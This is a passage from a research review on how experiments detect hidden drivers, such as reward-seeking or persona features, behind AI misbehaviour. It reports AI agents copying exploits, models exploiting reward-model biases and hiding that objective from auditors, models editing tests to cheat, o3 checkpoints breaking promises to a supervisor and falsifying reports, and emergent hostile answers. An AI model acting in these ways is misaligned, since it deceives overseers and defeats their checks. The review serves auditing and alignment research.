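The agents' own behaviour largely determined who had a cheating neighbour, unlike in the controlled experiments, so a shared cause could contribute to this gap. One possible shared cause is the problem the agents were given. The networks used two problems, and on the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

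This effect could be large. Suppose half of the agents work on a problem where each cheats independently with probability 0.3, and the other half work on one where nobody cheats. On the first problem, 88% of agents have at least one cheater among their six neighbours. Across both problems, 30% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 3% of the rest, although no agent influences another. Comparing agents within each problem would remove this source of correlation.

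Other shared influences would remain. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Neighbours who see the same honest agents fail might therefore both start to cheat.

The controlled experiments make it likely that imitation explains part of the gap between 44% and 2%, but the gap does not measure how much. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, as expected if it spread, but there was no network without a planted cheater for comparison. A fairer test would compare the planted cheater's six neighbours with agents elsewhere in the first round after the cheat, because Vaid controlled where that cheat appeared. He also controlled which networks had honest agents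 that posted warnings, and these warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

Outside the laboratory, agents may also choose what they see. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that read the board would therefore have cheated more often than others even if its messages had no effect on them.

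## How have experiments found hidden drivers shared by many behaviours?

A hidden driver isn't in the text, so researchers can't change it just by rewriting an answer. Some train a known objective into a model and see which behaviours result. Others strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity, or change what the model believes its graders reward. All of these experiments compare versions of a model that differ in the supposed driver, so researchers can study a trained objective even though it stays constant across any one model's conversations.

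### Training an objective into a model

Developers often train a language model to write replies that score highly with a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judges. Reward models have flaws. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open one, Skywork-V2-8B, often gives higher scores to replies with redundant spacing or made-up content. A language model trained with a flawed reward model might learn a separate habit for each flaw, or it might learn a single aim, to write whatever reward models score highly.

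Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, deliberately gave a model a single aim. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited the few they had left out of this second stage.

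If the behaviours were separate habits, learning to put chocolate in recipes should not change how a model writes poems, even if it has read that reward models give high scores to odd features in poetry. If a single aim drives them all, each behaviour requires that aim and a belief about what reward models score highly. The documents supply all of the beliefs, and training on some of the biases supplies the aim, so the remaining behaviours should appear without further training.

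The documents alone might also produce the held-back behaviours, if they describe AI models that behave in these ways and the model imitates them. So the important comparison is between the model before and after its training on the other biases. A second check is whether the model also adopts odd behaviours that the documents never mention. If it does, the training may just have made its behaviour odder in general.

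Anthropic later repeated the procedure with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, again using documents about 52 biases. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that this model also pursued the objective in situations unlike its training and hid the objective from automated questioning.

Transfer can also mean that a model has learned a skill. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models to exploit some flaws in the programs that check their code, then tested them on other flaws. GPT-OSS models exploited the new flaws more often whether or not anyone asked them to, but Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. The Qwen models may have become better at cheating without becoming more inclined to cheat, so if a test always asks for cheating, researchers could mistake the skill for a motive.

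Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training, and the model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice. When the beneficial training covered only one domain, seemingly unrelated behaviours still improved somewhat. This is evidence against the model having learned a separate habit in each domain, but several things could have spread, for example better judgement, a more cautious persona or a wish to satisfy graders.

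### Could auditors find the objective?

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included unusual prompts, searches of the data and analysis of internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

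The training documents openly described the biases, which made the searches easier. This help would often be missing in practice, because training documents might not describe an objective that developed as a side effect of training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test of auditing methods. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which makes 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

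| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
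| Conversation, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activity. They rely on a helper model that writes many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than conversation alone. More evidence didn't always help. The summaries raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that defer to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare.

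Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, the plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations. When they used example conversations instead, the tool's advantage was modest, and largely disappeared when they added the stronger training against confessing. A success rate from planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how often auditors would find an objective that nobody planted. Most of these tests also require the auditor only to find a behaviour, whereas the teams in the earlier game had to find an aim behind dozens of behaviours.

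### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a shared driver that they had not intended to plant. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. These answers included praise for dictators and suggestions that AIs should rule over humans.

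In a control experiment, the researchers trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. This training did not produce the broad change, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. The questions were asked in separate conversations, so one bad answer could not have led to the next.

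*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in other fields and after reinforcement learning. It traces the effect to features of the model's internal activity that correspond to badly behaved characters.

To find such features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, **x**. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, **d**ᵢ, and approximates the list as

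**x** ≈ **b** + Σ aᵢ**d**ᵢ,

where **b** is a constant and almost all the strengths aᵢ are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. They can compare the strengths before and after the narrow training to see which features changed most. They then steer the model by adding a multiple of one direction to **x** while it writes, or subtracting it, and check whether its behaviour changes.

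The 2025 paper found that a "toxic persona" feature was particularly effective at controlling misaligned behaviour. Strengthening the feature increased this behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. The feature could also distinguish misaligned models from others, and sometimes revealed misalignment before tests of the models' answers did. Further training on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to ethics or safety.

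*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas used to get around safety rules, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It also brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

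These steering experiments rule out the possibility that the feature is only a by-product, like a warning light that comes on when an engine overheats, because changing a by-product would not change the answers. If the same change to the feature affects answers to many unrelated questions in separate conversations, the feature is a common cause of those answers, at least while someone is steering it.

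### Can a direction control a behaviour without being its usual cause?

It can, even if steering works both ways. Suppose that a model's tendency to misbehave is the sum of a persona feature, p, and everything else, q. Both start at 0, and narrow training raises p to 1 and q to 3:

| Version of the model | p | q | Tendency to misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, with 4 added to p | 4 | 0 | 4 |
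| After narrow training | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After narrow training, with 4 subtracted from p | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| After narrow training, with p returned to its original value | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Adding to p reproduces the full effect of training and subtracting from p removes it, but p accounts for only a quarter of the change. The last row gives the right answer because it reverses only what training did to p. To measure how much of emergent misalignment passes through a feature, researchers should therefore return the feature to the level it had on the same prompts before training. A larger change measures only how much influence the feature could have.

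A strong push can also change behaviour simply by disrupting the model, so experiments usually compare it with a push of the same size in a random direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this control both when producing misalignment and when removing it. It treats the control as mandatory because a model may store several concepts in overlapping directions, so a push aimed at one concept can affect others.

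The same paper extracts a small set of persona directions from the original model, before any narrow training, so the directions can't have been fitted to misaligned models after the fact. A direction found by comparing misaligned models with normal ones may merely describe what the misaligned models have in common. Earlier work had found that separately trained misaligned models shift in nearly the same direction, which makes sense if training reuses something the model already has.

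Researchers disagree about what harmful training changes in a model. In the persona account, the model can still represent many characters, but its assistant becomes more like the harmful ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that the model's ability to keep characters distinct breaks down instead. It proposes an experiment to tell these explanations apart. During the harmful training, researchers would also train the model to keep answering questionnaires in character exactly as it did before. If the other characters stayed distinct but the assistant still became harmful, the breakdown would not be necessary for that change.

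A direction can also be useful before anyone knows what it represents. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, notes that a direction for a trait such as maliciousness can be used to influence a model's behaviour but does not explain the model's full conception of "evil".

### Changing what a model believes its graders reward

A model driven to help its users and one driven to get high scores will behave identically as long as graders reward helpfulness. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but behaves as intended because it reasons that a grader would probably notice cheating. He calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. Reward hacking, by contrast, is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, and it doesn't require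 reasoning about reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two motives by changing models' beliefs. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks about what graders prefer, rather than just putting the claims in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

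Changing a model's belief about what one party likes doesn't show which party the model is trying to please. Suppose the documents claim that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use them. It may be trying to please graders, or it may have inferred that users like them too and be trying to please users. The researchers saw this problem in early tests, where models trained to please one party changed their behaviour about equally whichever party the documents described.

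They therefore set the grader, G, against another party, D, in two copies of the same model. The first copy learns that G prefers feature f and D prefers the opposite. The second learns the reverse. The grader gap is

rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

The documents for both copies covered both options, so if they simply made list comprehensions more prominent, the effect would cancel out. A model that followed D would have a negative gap. The documents described only what the parties preferred and never showed an AI system complying, so they contained no examples of compliance to imitate.

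The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it put graders slightly ahead of users for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards graders.

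They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They measured three aspects of coding style and compared graders with users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws, which required 36 retrained models per checkpoint. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

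The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing graders reward completing the task | Broke its promise, believing graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that graders reward honesty caused the larger change. The early and late checkpoints differed similarly in a second test, which tempted models to falsify reports to regulators. One kind of belief thus affected both coding style and honesty, as expected if reward-seeking were a shared driver.

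Models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provide an independent check. Reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For one coding feature, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

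The conclusion assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check whether the retrained models had changed in other ways. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better, or think for longer and so recall more of them, although the researchers examined these explanations and found them inadequate. The upward trend came from a single training run and was weaker on some tasks.

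In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, which is open and has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may not have detected it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

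### Why might varied training favour reward-seeking?

An AI could earn reward without thinking about it, by learning a separate local skill for each kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training would favour reward-seeking instead. In the mathematical model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill. Training makes the more successful approach more common, and the AI gets better at whichever approach it uses more.

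With a single kind of task, the local skill can win by improving quickly. More kinds of task give an advantage to whatever transfers between them. Suppose that practice on one kind of task improves reward-seeking on every other kind by a tenth as much, while local skills do not transfer. With n kinds of task, reward-seeking on each improves

1 + 0.1(n − 1)

times as fast as it would with that kind alone. This is twice as fast with 11 kinds of task and 11 times as fast with 101. Local skills get no such boost, so reward-seeking can eventually win even if it was very rare at first.

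This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that practising one approach never improves the other. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of general strategy.

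Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

The trend in o3 is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it, because the checkpoints differ in how long they had been trained. A direct test would give two copies of a model equal amounts of training, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and compare their grader gaps.

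### Detecting a driver and naming it

All of these experiments can detect that something connects several behaviours, but identifying it requires further assumptions. A similar limit applies to the additive-noise methods, which recover a hidden cause only up to relabelling. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to develop rather than the others.

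Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a general proof of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by its reward function, R, which represents what it wants, and its planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour. Together, these produce a policy, π, the agent's complete rule for choosing what to do:

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R. If agents were perfectly rational, p would be known and R would be much easier to infer. But real agents make mistakes, and different combinations of wants and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. Take a model that flatters every user who sounds proud and nobody else:

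| What the model wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To flatter proud users and nobody else | Perfectly |
| To avoid flattering proud users, and to flatter everyone else | It always does the opposite of what it wants |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that ignores wants |
| Approval | Well, but it believes that only proud users reward flattery |

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity, in the sense of low Kolmogorov complexity, K, does not help. The argument has two steps:

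1. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour can be used to calculate π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a constant.
2. A short, fixed program can turn π into any of the first three explanations in the table. For the first, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else. Each of these explanations therefore has a complexity of at most K(π) plus a constant.

So the true explanation can be simpler than these three by at most a constant. It may well be more complex, because it contains information about wants and mistakes that the behaviour alone does not.

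The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this reasoning may prove too much. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and one could construct equally empty splits there, yet preferring simple explanations seems to work well in physics. The constants matter too, since a difference that the theorem ignores could be large enough to favour the true explanation in practice.

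Another response is to accept the proof and add assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn both what an agent wants and the systematic mistakes it makes. They assumed either that they knew what the agent wanted in some tasks, or that its planning was close to perfect. Under the first assumption, one can learn how the agent plans from those tasks and then infer what it wants in others, provided that it plans in the same way.

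Researchers can also experiment on AI models, as well as observe them. Højmark and colleagues observed how models' behaviour changed with their beliefs about what graders prefer, which rules out a fixed rule that ignores those preferences. But a model with no wants could still follow a rule that specifies one behaviour for each belief, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to this larger set of observations too.

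For some purposes, this may not matter. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a description that helps predict what a model will do, and doesn't assume that any part of the model corresponds to it. In that sense, "reward-seeking" is a good name for the late o3 checkpoint's driver if it correctly predicts how the checkpoint behaves when its beliefs about graders change again.

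The name given to a hidden driver matters when the possible names imply different behaviour. A model that values approval for its own sake may keep trying to please a grader that can no longer affect its training, whereas a model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would have no reason to. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model documents saying that the grader can still affect its training, and another copy documents saying that it can't, provided each copy believed what it read.
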